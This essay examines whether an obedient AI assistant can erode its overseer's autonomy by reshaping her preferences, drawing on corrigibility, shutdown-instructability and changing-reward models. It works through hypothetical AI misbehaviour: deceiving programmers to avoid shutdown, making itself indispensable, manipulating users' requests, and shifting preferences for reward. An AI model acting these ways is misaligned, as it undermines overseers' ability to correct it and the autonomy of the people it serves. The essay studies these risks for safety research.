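# Can an Obedient AI Erode Autonomy by Changing What Its Overseers Want?

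## The question and the concepts behind it

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. One of its simplest aims is obedience, which means that the system does what its user instructs and stops when told to. This aim does not concern why the user gives those instructions. Someone who works with an AI assistant every day may come to want different things because of how the assistant works. Her instructions then change too, and the assistant still follows them faithfully. When does such a change leave her less autonomous, meaning less able to govern her life by preferences that are her own?

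Her satisfaction with the assistant does not show whether it respects her agency. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. They attribute this problem to a common assumption in alignment research that preferences are stable and exist independently of the system trying to learn them. They cite decades of work in psychology and economics against that assumption. For instance, people come to value an option more after choosing it, and hunger or a shortage of money changes how long they are willing to wait for a reward.

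### Obedience, preference and autonomy

An overseer is anyone who instructs an AI system and can correct or stop it, so both an ordinary chatbot user and an engineer at the company that built the chatbot are overseers. People disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned with an overseer. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a system that follows a person's instructions from one that serves her intentions, preferences, interests or values. The usual warning about following instructions is the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for but not what he wanted. An overseer whose wants have changed gets what she asks for, and it is what she now wants, so the doubt is about the wants themselves. Researchers use the word corrigibility for a standard stricter than obedience. It also requires,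 among other things, that the system not manipulate or deceive its overseer.

A preference, in the narrow sense, is a ranking of one thing above another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, propose a much wider definition that includes any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. The wide sense suits this subject better because an overseer's habits, tastes or idea of her job may shift. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values, and these layers can conflict. People also have preferences about their preferences, as when someone notices a racist instinct in herself and wishes it gone. They may also care how their preferences are formed, and object to having acquired one through subliminal advertising even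 if they don't mind the preference itself.

To be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions that philosophers have proposed into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own, and accounts differ most over these. Autonomy is distinct from freedom, which is roughly the ability to act on one's desires without constraint. An overseer whose every instruction takes effect may therefore be very free and still lack autonomy. A person can also lack autonomy in only one part of her life. An addicted smoker, for example, may be autonomous in general yet have no control over her smoking. An AI system could likewise weaken someone's autonomy over a single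 part of her work while she remains a competent adult.

An adaptive preference is one shaped by what a person can or cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster made a standard example of the fable in which a fox calls grapes sour once he finds them out of reach. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) stresses that people don't intend the preference changes in Elster's cases, a feature that matters for AI. Feminist philosophers often use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* applies it to preferences that people unconsciously fit to oppressive social conditions, and treats excessive deference to other people's wishes as a separate problem.

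Adaptation is only one way for preferences to change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also lists drift, learning, reflection and volition, which means deliberate change, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it better. When a person learns or reasons her way to a new preference, it is in a sense better informed than the old one. The paper argues that drift, adaptation and volition offer no such assurance. A person's current preferences are therefore not a neutral target for an AI system, because the system can help to shift them, satisfy the new ones and still meet its target.

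### Changing beliefs, changing wants, removing options

People often use one name for three kinds of influence an AI system can have on someone. It can change what she believes, change what she wants, or take options away from her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish beliefs from wants by their function. A belief serves to describe how the world is, while a want serves to bring something about in it.

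The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow that shows the difference between changing someone's beliefs and changing their options. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends, in front of a police officer, that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist there sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in for that reason. The man has changed the officer's beliefs, but he has left the psychiatrist's beliefs unchanged and removed her option of sending him home, which she would still prefer.

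What people want often depends on what they believe. Kanwal and Tran report from their own earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. But wants can also change when beliefs don't. Most formal models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, rejects this restriction and presents a model in which a preference can change with no measurable change in belief. Similarly, patients seem more willing to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. The figures are equivalent, so it is hard to say what new fact the patient has learned. Checking an assistant's statements for accuracy may therefore not be enough to protect an overseer, because her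 wants could change even if every statement passed.

Options also affect wants. Franklin and colleagues point to evidence that people tend to prefer activities they find easier, and that practice builds skill. A person who stops doing something therefore gets worse at it, finds it harder, and likes it less, which makes her less likely to return to it. This can happen without anyone forbidding the activity or telling her whether it is worth doing. Behavioural scientists count time and resources as part of a person's opportunity to act, and skill as part of her capability, so an overseer may keep full permission to do a task but lose most of what she would need to do it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that a user can keep the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made without controlling the action it carries out.

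### Persuasion and manipulation

An assistant that changes an overseer's mind by giving her good reasons seems to do her no wrong. This judgment relies on a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable version of it. Rational persuasion is open about its goals, offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades her capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information. The paper treats deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, and it excludes coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, from manipulation. It also separates two harms. Manipulation harms a person as a process, even when it fails,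 because it tries to subvert her deliberation. It may also harm her through its outcome, if the resulting belief or action is bad for her.

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Some accounts describe it as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden. But nagging and guilt trips are manipulative and easy to notice, and if all non-rational influence counted, dressing smartly for a job interview would be manipulation, which few people think it is. Other accounts describe manipulation as trickery that puts the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. A third group describes it as pressure that stops short of coercion. These accounts, too, handle some cases well and others badly. Praise from an AI assistant is a disputed case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of ordinary manipulative tactics includes charming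 people into wanting to please and making someone doubt her own judgement until she relies on advice, but sincere, open praise involves no concealment or threat.

Another difficulty is whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose an algorithm tests many versions of a website and keeps those that hold people's attention longest. It may settle on features that would count as manipulative if a human designer had chosen them on purpose. Some philosophers say that manipulation needs no intention. Others could insist that it does and conclude that the algorithm manipulates nobody, or allow that it manipulates in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulation as influence exerted without concern for whether it shows people genuine reasons. This account looks the most useful for an obedient assistant because it does not require a plan to lead the overseer astray, and the assistant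 may well have had none.

Whether an assistant has manipulated its overseer and whether she has lost autonomy are separate questions. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that opens up careries and sharpens her critical thinking, and the student may end up more autonomous overall. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation typically leaves the target to make her own choice, so its wrongness has little to do with autonomy. Autonomy can also be lost without manipulation, as the fox's case shows. Finding that an assistant never manipulated anyone would therefore not rule out a preference that has adapted to circumstances the assistant helped to create.

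### The editor example

In an invented case, a newspaper editor uses an AI assistant that drafts layouts, sorts incoming stories and keeps her calendar. At the start, she wants to choose the front page herself. It is her favorite part of the job, and she would want to do it even if someone else did it equally well. This kind of attachment is common. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want to hand over to AI agents, participants considered how much they valued taking part in an activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. Over the year, the assistant follows every instruction the editor gives, and she can overrule it on any page on any day. By the end of the year, it chooses the front page on her instructions, and she no longer wants to choose it herself. When asked, she says she is content. The case has three versions, and all of this is true in each.

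In version A, the way the work is arranged has left her without the time or the skill to choose. As the assistant took over small tasks, she told it to fill the hours it had saved, and it booked budget meetings and calls with advertisers, which now run past the page's deadline. On the rare evenings when she works on the layout, she has not read enough of the day's copy to compare the stories, and she chooses slowly and badly. Nobody has argued that she should give the task up, but at some point she stopped wanting it.

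In version B, she has the time and can still pick a lead story as well as ever, but the assistant has constantly praised delegation. When she hands over a decision, it tells her that strong leaders know what to let go. When she chooses the page herself, it promptly carries out her choice and remarks that her attention is worth more elsewhere. None of these remarks is plainly false, and she hears several a day for a year.

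In Version C, she thinks for some weeks, talks to her deputy and two retired editors, and decides that she would rather spend her evenings training young reporters. She still feels the pull of the front page, so she asks the assistant to help her lose it by no longer showing her draft layouts and by reminding her of her reasons when she wavers. The assistant does both, and after some months the pull is gone. Elster calls this deliberate changing of one's own desires "character planning". Franklin and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ben Colburn, place it with learning among the acceptable ways for preferences to change.

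Even version C is open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that a person whose choices are severely constrained lacks autonomy, no matter how freely she entered that condition. Critics reply that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. The editor has constrained herself far less than the people discussed in that debate, since she can take the page back tomorrow. But she may never think to do so, because she asked the assistant to keep the drafts out of sight.

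### What a good test has to do

A test here is any criterion for distinguishing preferences a person formed autonomously from those she did not. It should identify preferences that an influence has installed in her without condemning ordinary learning. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a test could condemn every change or none. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states the joint requirement for AI systems: they should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes matters in practice because many users have no settled preferences for an assistant to leave alone. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that AI agents wrongly assume users already know what they want, and that they should help users construct their preferences. If the assistant had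 improved the editor's taste by showing her a hundred fine front pages, a sound test would allow that change.

A test must also be usable. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so an assistant or an auditor has to infer them from what people do and say, and Kanwal and Tran note that asking can itself shape the answer. Some tests also need a baseline, the course a person's preferences would have taken without the AI. The editor lived through her year only with the AI, so someone would have to estimate how her preferences would have developed without it. Even a good estimate may be the wrong standard. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path already contains serious harm, such as addiction.

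Another concern is needless paternalism, which means overriding people for their own good without sufficient cause. Autonomy is supposed to protect against this, because a person who counts as autonomous has a strong claim to make her own decisions. If a test too readily classifies her preferences as not her own, she loses that protection. Philosophers who write about basic autonomy, the minimal status of being able to speak for oneself, therefore want it to cover most adults. If most users of AI assistants failed a test for basic autonomy, the test would be flawed.

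Finally, a test should not rely on a judgement that the AI has shaped. Asking the editor whether, on reflection, she approves of no longer wanting to choose may not meet this requirement. Critics of theories that base autonomy on reflection have long pointed out that oppression or manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as easily as her everyday desires, and an assistant that has talked to the editor every day for a year has had ample opportunity to affect both. If a further judgement is then needed to check the reflective one, that judgement needs checking too, and the regress has no obvious end. This requirement is also in strong tension with the protection from paternalism, because the more reason there is to set the editor's own judgement aside, the more the test has to rely on someone else's view of what she ought to want.

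## What following instructions guarantees, and what it leaves open

An alternative to relying on the overseer's judgement is to place requirements on the AI system. If the system meets the right conditions, perhaps nobody needs to ask whether the overseer approves of what she has come to want. Corrigibility is the best-developed set of such conditions. There is a proof that a version of it keeps a person in control, but this control is narrower than autonomy.

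### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

The technical sense of the word comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum conditions:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
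3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tell the programmers.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

The second condition was meant to cover the programmers of a future AI more capable than people, so applying it to someone who uses an assistant at work stretches it a little.

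Manipulation is on the list because most goals give an agent a reason for it. An agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to talk the programmers out of pressing the button. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 points to the agent, shutting down on request is worth 2, and the programmers are as likely to press the button as not. If it doesn't interfere, the agent expects 6 points. If a deception lowers the task's value by one point but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, the agent expects 8.3 points, so it does better by deceiving them. Setting the reward for shutdown too high gives the agent a reason to get the programmers to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. If both outcomes are worth 10, the agent gains nothing from either kind of manipulation. This approach, called utility indifference, removes the motive to influence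 whether the programmers press the button, but Soares and colleagues did not find that it met all their conditions.

Later work has made progress on getting systems to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a training method that scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates. The system therefore gains nothing by resisting an update. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. All of this concerns how a system responds when an overseer wants to correct it, so it does not apply once the overseer has stopped wanting to.

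### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned the informal idea into a model in which one can prove things. They restrict it to a single instruction, to shut down or carry on, and events happen in a fixed order:

- D₁: the AI makes a first decision, which may affect the person.
- H: the person makes a request. H = 0 means "shut down".
- D₂: the AI makes a second decision, whether to comply.
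- S: the system either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running. This includes any other agents it has created, which might carry on after it has decided to stop.
- U: the person ends up with some level of utility, where zero is neutral.

They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies three conditions. The simplest is obedience, which requires the AI to shut down with certainty when the request is set to "shut down": P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. In the mathematics of causation, "do" means setting the request by hand, whatever the person would otherwise have said. A weaker rule would require only that the AI shut down when someone actually asks, and an AI could meet that rule by making sure nobody ever asked.

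The second condition concerns the person, because obedience is of little use if she gives the wrong instruction. She is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever she can expect, given her information, to be worse off letting the AI continue than stopping it. She still counts as vigilant if she requests shutdown more often than she needs to. The AI has to ensure that she is vigilant with probability one, so the condition constrains how the AI treats her.

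An AI could satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant person will leave it on if switching it off would be a disaster. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, caution, which requires that shutting the AI down leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. An assistant would probably fail this condition if it had taken over so much of a newspaper's work that no edition could appear without it.

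Together the three conditions guarantee that the AI does the person no harm on balance. Whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI stops. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. So she does at least as well overall as she would have with the AI shut down, and under the caution condition, shutting it down is no worse for her than neutral.

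### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt illustrate the model with a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The person either values the conversation (L = 1) or doesn't (L = 0), with equal probability. If the chatbot keeps running, she gains 1 when she values the conversation and loses 1 when she doesn't. If it shuts down, she gets 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, she asks for what she wants. If it does, her request flips, so she asks to continue when she would be better off stopping, and vice versa.

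They compare two policies. Under respect-obey, the chatbot doesn't manipulate her and does what she asks. Under manipulate-invert, it manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she asks. The same equations also apply to a third policy, manipulating her and then obeying, which matters more for an obedient AI.

| Policy | She doesn't value the chat | She values the chat | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
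| Respect-obey | Asks to stop; it stops (0) | Asks to continue; it continues (+1) | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert | Asks to continue; it stops (0) | Asks to stop; it continues (+1) | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-obey | Asks to continue; it continues (−1) | Asks to stop; it stops (0) | −1/2 |

Respect-obey and manipulate-invert shut down in the same cases and leave her equally well off, so someone who looked only at the results could not tell that she has no control under manipulate-invert. Obedience distinguishes the two, because the manipulate-invert chatbot keeps running when she tells it to stop. Manipulate-obey fully satisfies the obedience condition but is the worst of the three for her. It fails on vigilance, because she asks to continue when she should ask to stop.

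So the model identifies one kind of obedient manipulator. But manipulation in this example changes only what she asks for, not what she values. Carey and Everitt don't consider the case where the conversation changes L itself, but a small change to their example covers it. Suppose the chatbot's first move makes her value the conversation whether or not she did before, and it then does whatever she asks. She always asks to continue, so it continues and she gains 1. The chatbot meets all three conditions: it would stop if she told it to, she never fails to ask when she should, and switching it off would do no harm. Its average score of 1 is twice that of respect-obey.

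This verdict depends on measuring her utility by the values she ends up with. If her original values are used instead, she fails to ask for shutdown in half the cases, and the chatbot fails on vigilance. The three conditions don't specify which values to use, because they all take a utility function as given.

### Non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt say their conditions protect autonomy as well as welfare. Their argument relies on non-obstruction, an idea they take from Alexander Turner. To test whether a person is truly in control of an AI, they propose asking what would happen if she changed her mind. An AI is non-obstructive for a given set of possible changes in her values and behaviour if, under every change in the set, she would do at least as well with the AI running as with it shut down.

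Manipulate-invert fails this test. If the user stops caring about the conversation and just wants the chatbot to obey her, it still does the opposite of what she asks. Her average utility falls to −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down. The chatbot served her before only because it had correctly worked out what she wanted then.

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 states that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. The first direction follows the same reasoning as the guarantee against harm. If the overseer is still vigilant after her values change, she will ask for shutdown when she needs it, and the AI will comply. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt show that if obedience or vigilance ever fails, they can construct a change of values under which she suffers an arbitrarily large loss. The theorem does not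 require caution, so a non-obstructive AI may still have made itself indispensable.

This is a real result about control, and I would not expect weaker conditions to produce it. It means whatever the person comes to want, within the stated limits, the AI won't obstruct her.

That is closer to freedom than to autonomy, because the theorem takes any change in her values as given from outside the model. It does not distinguish a change the AI caused from one she reasoned her way to.

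The theorem is also restricted to changes that preserve vigilance. Carey and Everitt include this restriction because a person may pay less attention to the AI after her values shift, or may have counted as vigilant before only because she never had reason to ask for shutdown. Either could plausibly be true of someone who has used a helpful assistant for a year. The newspaper editor who no longer cares about choosing the front page may also have stopped looking closely at how the assistant chooses it, and in that case the theorem does not cover her. Later proofs rely on similar assumptions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, and offers a design that secures both if people are mildly vigilant.

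Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI that meets their conditions can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown, but can still influence a person's mood, her preferences, and her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good that letting it continue is worthwhile on balance. Their example is an AI that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. An office assistant could meet the same requirement with a much smaller benefit, such as saving its user several hours a week.

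### Whether a manipulative AI counts as corrigible

Soares and colleagues' 2015 condition closes this gap in the formal version only for an AI that sets out to change what people want. It forbids attempts to manipulate the overseer, so an AI that makes such an attempt is not corrigible. Carey and Everitt point out that the condition therefore concerns the agent's intentions. They defined their own conditions by behaviour, partly because behaviour is easier to test. In version A of the editor example, the assistant booked the meetings the editor told it to book, and it may not have attempted to manipulate her.

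An AI with no motive to influence someone can still influence her. In causal indifference, one method that Carey and Everitt examine, the AI chooses its actions as if they could not affect whether the person asks for shutdown. It then has no reason to steer her request, but its actions may still affect whether she makes one. To show that the method works, Carey and Everitt have to assume separately that an indifferent AI leaves people vigilant. They also note that the method gives the AI no incentive to inform people properly.

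Unintended influence is a familiar concern in the wider literature. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, cites the argument that nobody can fully anticipate how a technology will affect people's actions and, through them, their values. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes describes a possible future AI that wants people to feel good and also wants to respect social norms. It might gradually and unintentionally shift those norms towards whatever produces the most pleasure. Neither source measures the effect, and Byrnes's case is speculative. But the objection holds only if unintended influence is impossible or harmless, and there is little reason to think it is either.

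One could widen the definition to forbid a corrigible AI from changing an overseer's preferences even by accident. That would rule out the assistant in version A, but also one that improved the editor's taste. Telling these two assistants apart requires the kind of test the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ordering the AI to leave one's values alone

An overseer could instruct an obedient AI not to change what she values. This may work well in crude cases. An editor who noticed the constant praise for delegation in version B could tell the assistant to stop, and it would. But she has to notice the influence before she can give that order, and she has to say what counts as changing her values if she wants to forbid it in general.

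Byrnes doubts that anyone can distinguish counsel from manipulation in a principled way. People tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, and even a true fact can change what someone wants. Byrnes discusses a stopgap suggested by Max Harms, who has developed a detailed proposal for corrigible AI. It would penalise the AI for any difference between the person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms concedes that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the drawback is greater than Harms allows, though he has since added that this may be an overstatement. The same drawback appears in formal models of AI influence.

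A more promising order would tell the AI to give information freely without aiming for any particular change in what the overseer wants. Byrnes finds this close to most people's intuitions about manipulation but rejects it because he wants future AI to explain difficult, unfamiliar truths. A good explainer cares whether the listener ends up understanding, and what people believe is closely connected to what they want. This objection seems stronger for an AI that advises on the future of civilisation than for one that lays out newspaper pages, which could do most of its work without trying to change the editor's mind about anything. The order would still not cover version A, where the change was a side effect.

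Soares and colleagues also see a problem with building penalties for manipulation into an agent's goals. If the agent still has something to gain by changing what its programmers believe, the penalty gives it a reason to look for methods that fall outside the definition of manipulation. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread. An agent that simply wants to follow its instructions would not look for loopholes, so the problem arises only when the agent has some other incentive, such as a chatbot's incentive to keep people talking.

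The overseer can also withdraw the order. If her values drift anyway, she may see the order as an outdated restriction and cancel it, and an obedient AI will comply. Making the order irrevocable would protect her earlier values but take away her ability to correct the system, which corrigibility is meant to preserve.

### Whether anything is lost for good

Another defence is that even if an obedient AI changes what people want, the change isn't permanent as long as they can still correct the AI. The editor can take back the front page tomorrow. This is a real advantage over a system that resists correction, and it helps most when someone else is watching. Her deputy might remark that she used to love the job, and if she then changes her mind, the assistant won't resist.

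But the ability to correct something helps only a person who might want to use it. If the influence has removed her wish to take the page back, she may keep that ability for years without it making any difference. Some losses are also hard to reverse. In version A she has lost skill as well as interest, and no instruction to the assistant will restore the skill. And a year spent acting on preferences that were not hers is a loss even if she later recovers her own.

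The defence also depends on why people need to be able to correct the AI. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, a forum post presenting Harms's ideas to a wider audience, describes corrigibility as a way to gain time during a dangerous period and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long term. If people are to use that time to work out what they want from AI, an AI that influences what they want could undermine the purpose of the delay.

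Alignment researchers have debated this informally on online forums. Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility tends to be self-correcting. An AI that has learned someone's values slightly wrong may preserve the mistake in every system it builds. But a corrigible AI with only a rough idea of that person's preferences can at least predict that they would want the idea improved, so an AI that starts out nearly corrigible should become more so. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction.

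Critics replied that the overseer can be wrong about her own values, in which case she and the AI form a system with distorted values that corrigibility does nothing to correct. A defender of Christiano's view answered that each new generation of a corrigible AI refers back to the same living people, so errors don't build up as they do in copies of copies. On this view, bad values could become locked in only if the AIs nudged people's preferences along the way, which the defender thought would be hard to bring about. Carey and Everitt's admission that an AI can meet their conditions while changing what people prefer suggests it would be easier. Another participant described how it could happen without deception. People grow up in a society that AI has partly built, and their corrections then shape the AI. Over several generations, this loop could settle in a state that people today would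 find appalling, even though the people living at each stage had approved the next step.

In a related exchange, a critic compared a corrigible superintelligence to a well-meaning messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers but leads them astray. A defender of corrigibility replied that it is still a large improvement, because people can order a harmful AI to stop and depend on their own philosophical competence rather than the AI's. He suggested limiting the AI's powers, confining it to a narrow domain, and having it explain its plans. The critic accepted that limits would reduce the risk of manipulation, but found it hard to imagine an AI that could understand people well enough to be corrigible and surpass them at strategy without also being exceptionally persuasive. Both eventually agreed that people in control of a very powerful tool could still settle on poor values because they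 lacked philosophical sophistication.

These exchanges are arguments about hypothetical systems, and much depends on whether careful reflection tends to bring people back to similar values whatever an AI has told them, which is still unknown. If it does, drift is temporary and the ability to correct the AI may be enough protection. If the result of reflection depends on where it starts and who takes part, an obedient AI could help people settle on any of several sets of values, and they might see no reason to change them.

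## Mathematical models of an AI that can change what people want

Carey and Everitt's conditions take the overseer's utility function as given, as does most of the mathematics of AI alignment. This work usually relies on a reward function, which scores each thing an AI system does by how good the person would judge it to be. Developers estimate this function from people's choices or ratings, then train the system to maximize its total score. If a person's judgements never change, the system can raise its total only by serving her better, but if its behaviour can change them, it can also do so by making her easier to please.

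In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four colleagues modelled AI systems that can change what people want. Their models show which training goals would reward a system for influencing people. The people and numbers in the models are invented, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real systems do this.

### A reward function that can change

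Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function. They replace the single reward function with a separate one for each state of mind the person can be in. Because an action by the AI can change the situation, the person's state of mind or both, the model uses T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in situation s when the person's state of mind is θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′.

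Every version of the person rates every action, including actions the AI would take while she was in a different state of mind. She can therefore object today to being manipulated tomorrow, even if she would be content with it then. An ordinary model could include her state of mind as one more fact about the situation, but the natural way to score an action would then be to use her opinion at the time of the action, which assumes that this version of her is the one that counts.

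In this model, a person's state of mind includes beliefs, emotions and tiredness as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her now, and such methods can't cleanly separate a change of values from hunger or a passing bias. Her reward function can therefore change without any change in what she values, and a change in it does not by itself mean she has lost autonomy.

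### The conspiracy example

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob rate the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, a goal called real-time reward. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he rates the first step −100, while he is still his natural self, and each later step 100, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 for doing nothing and 0 for influence. Over three, they are 30 and 100, so influence gives the higher total from the third step on. Over ten steps, its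 total is eight times that of doing nothing.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this goal, because they treat each click as the user's judgment at that moment. Whether deployed systems have learned to change people in this way is a separate, empirical question.

Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that ratings from different versions of a person share one scale and can be added up, which philosophers and economists dispute. Having natural Bob object more strongly the further ahead the AI plans would not help either, because influenced Bob could raise his enthusiasm to match, and both could keep escalating forever.

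Maximizing real-time reward can lead an AI to influence a person even if she prefers inaction both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her changed state. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10, while influencing her once and then doing nothing earns 25, because she rates both actions higher after she has changed.

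### Holding to the preferences someone starts with

An obvious remedy is to learn what the person wants at the start and score everything by that, but this can cause lock-in, which keeps preferences fixed when they would otherwise have changed. If Bob is in his natural state when the developers learn his preferences, the AI has nothing to gain from changing them and leaves him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories by then, the AI keeps showing them to him, although he would return to his natural state if it stopped. If he recovered by chance, the AI would influence him to believe them again.

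Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic case, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, since by then he may sincerely ask for the same encouragement.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 points a step by his own later ratings. Derek's preferences aren't locked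 in, since they change, but the assistant keeps serving the original ones.

Lock-in can also arise without any plan to keep a person the same. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and at each step moves it a fraction λ of the way towards her current values. The assistant's influence pulls her values a fraction α of the way back towards the model, which reflects her earlier values. She also learns from experience, which moves her values towards those that suit current conditions.

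If we ignore neighbours and random exploration, these equations imply that when conditions drift steadily, the user lags behind them by 1 + α/λ times as much as she would without the assistant, where α is the assistant's pull and λ is her learning rate. She lags twice as far if the pull equals her learning rate, and five times as far if it is four times her learning rate. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of fixed strength risks lock-in and that a more adaptive kind may reduce it. They also describe "trust traps", which arise because people in their model use an assistant more when it matches their values. Use can therefore stay high even as the person and assistant both stop matching the world around them.

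The size of the pull is an assumption, and so is the idea that people do better when their values fit their surroundings. By that measure, Elster's fox might do well, because his wants have come to fit what he can get. Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no ethical conclusions from their measure and note that resisting social pressure can be morally necessary. The model is more useful for showing how a faithful assistant could slow change than for judging which changes leave people more autonomous.

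### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whether an AI has influenced someone depends on what its behaviour is compared with, and Carroll and colleagues compare it with a policy of doing nothing. If the AI did nothing, a person's preferences could develop in various ways, each with some probability. The AI influences the person if its behaviour changes those probabilities. A training goal creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it involves influencing people in this sense.

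This definition is deliberately broad. It includes unintended side effects, so the assistant in version A of the editor example influenced the editor when it filled her evenings with meetings. It also includes keeping someone the same when she would otherwise have changed, which people tend to overlook when they talk about influence. The definition doesn't imply that influence is good or bad. The assistant in version C also influenced the editor, by helping her lose a desire she had decided to give up.

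The baseline is hard to specify outside an invented example. A recommender has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. In one case Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For the editor, doing nothing could mean having no assistant, or having one that sorts stories but never books a meeting. She would have spent the year differently in each case and might have ended it wanting different things. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where a baseline is especially hard to define.

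### How far ahead the system plans

If influencing Bob increases the AI's total reward only from the third step, developers could protect natural Bob by training the AI to look no more than two steps ahead. A shorter horizon rules out plans that take longer to carry out, and it leaves less time to make up the reward initially lost by influencing him. For simple cases with two states of mind and a change that cannot be undone, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising real-time reward will influence a person once its horizon is long enough, provided her long-run average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

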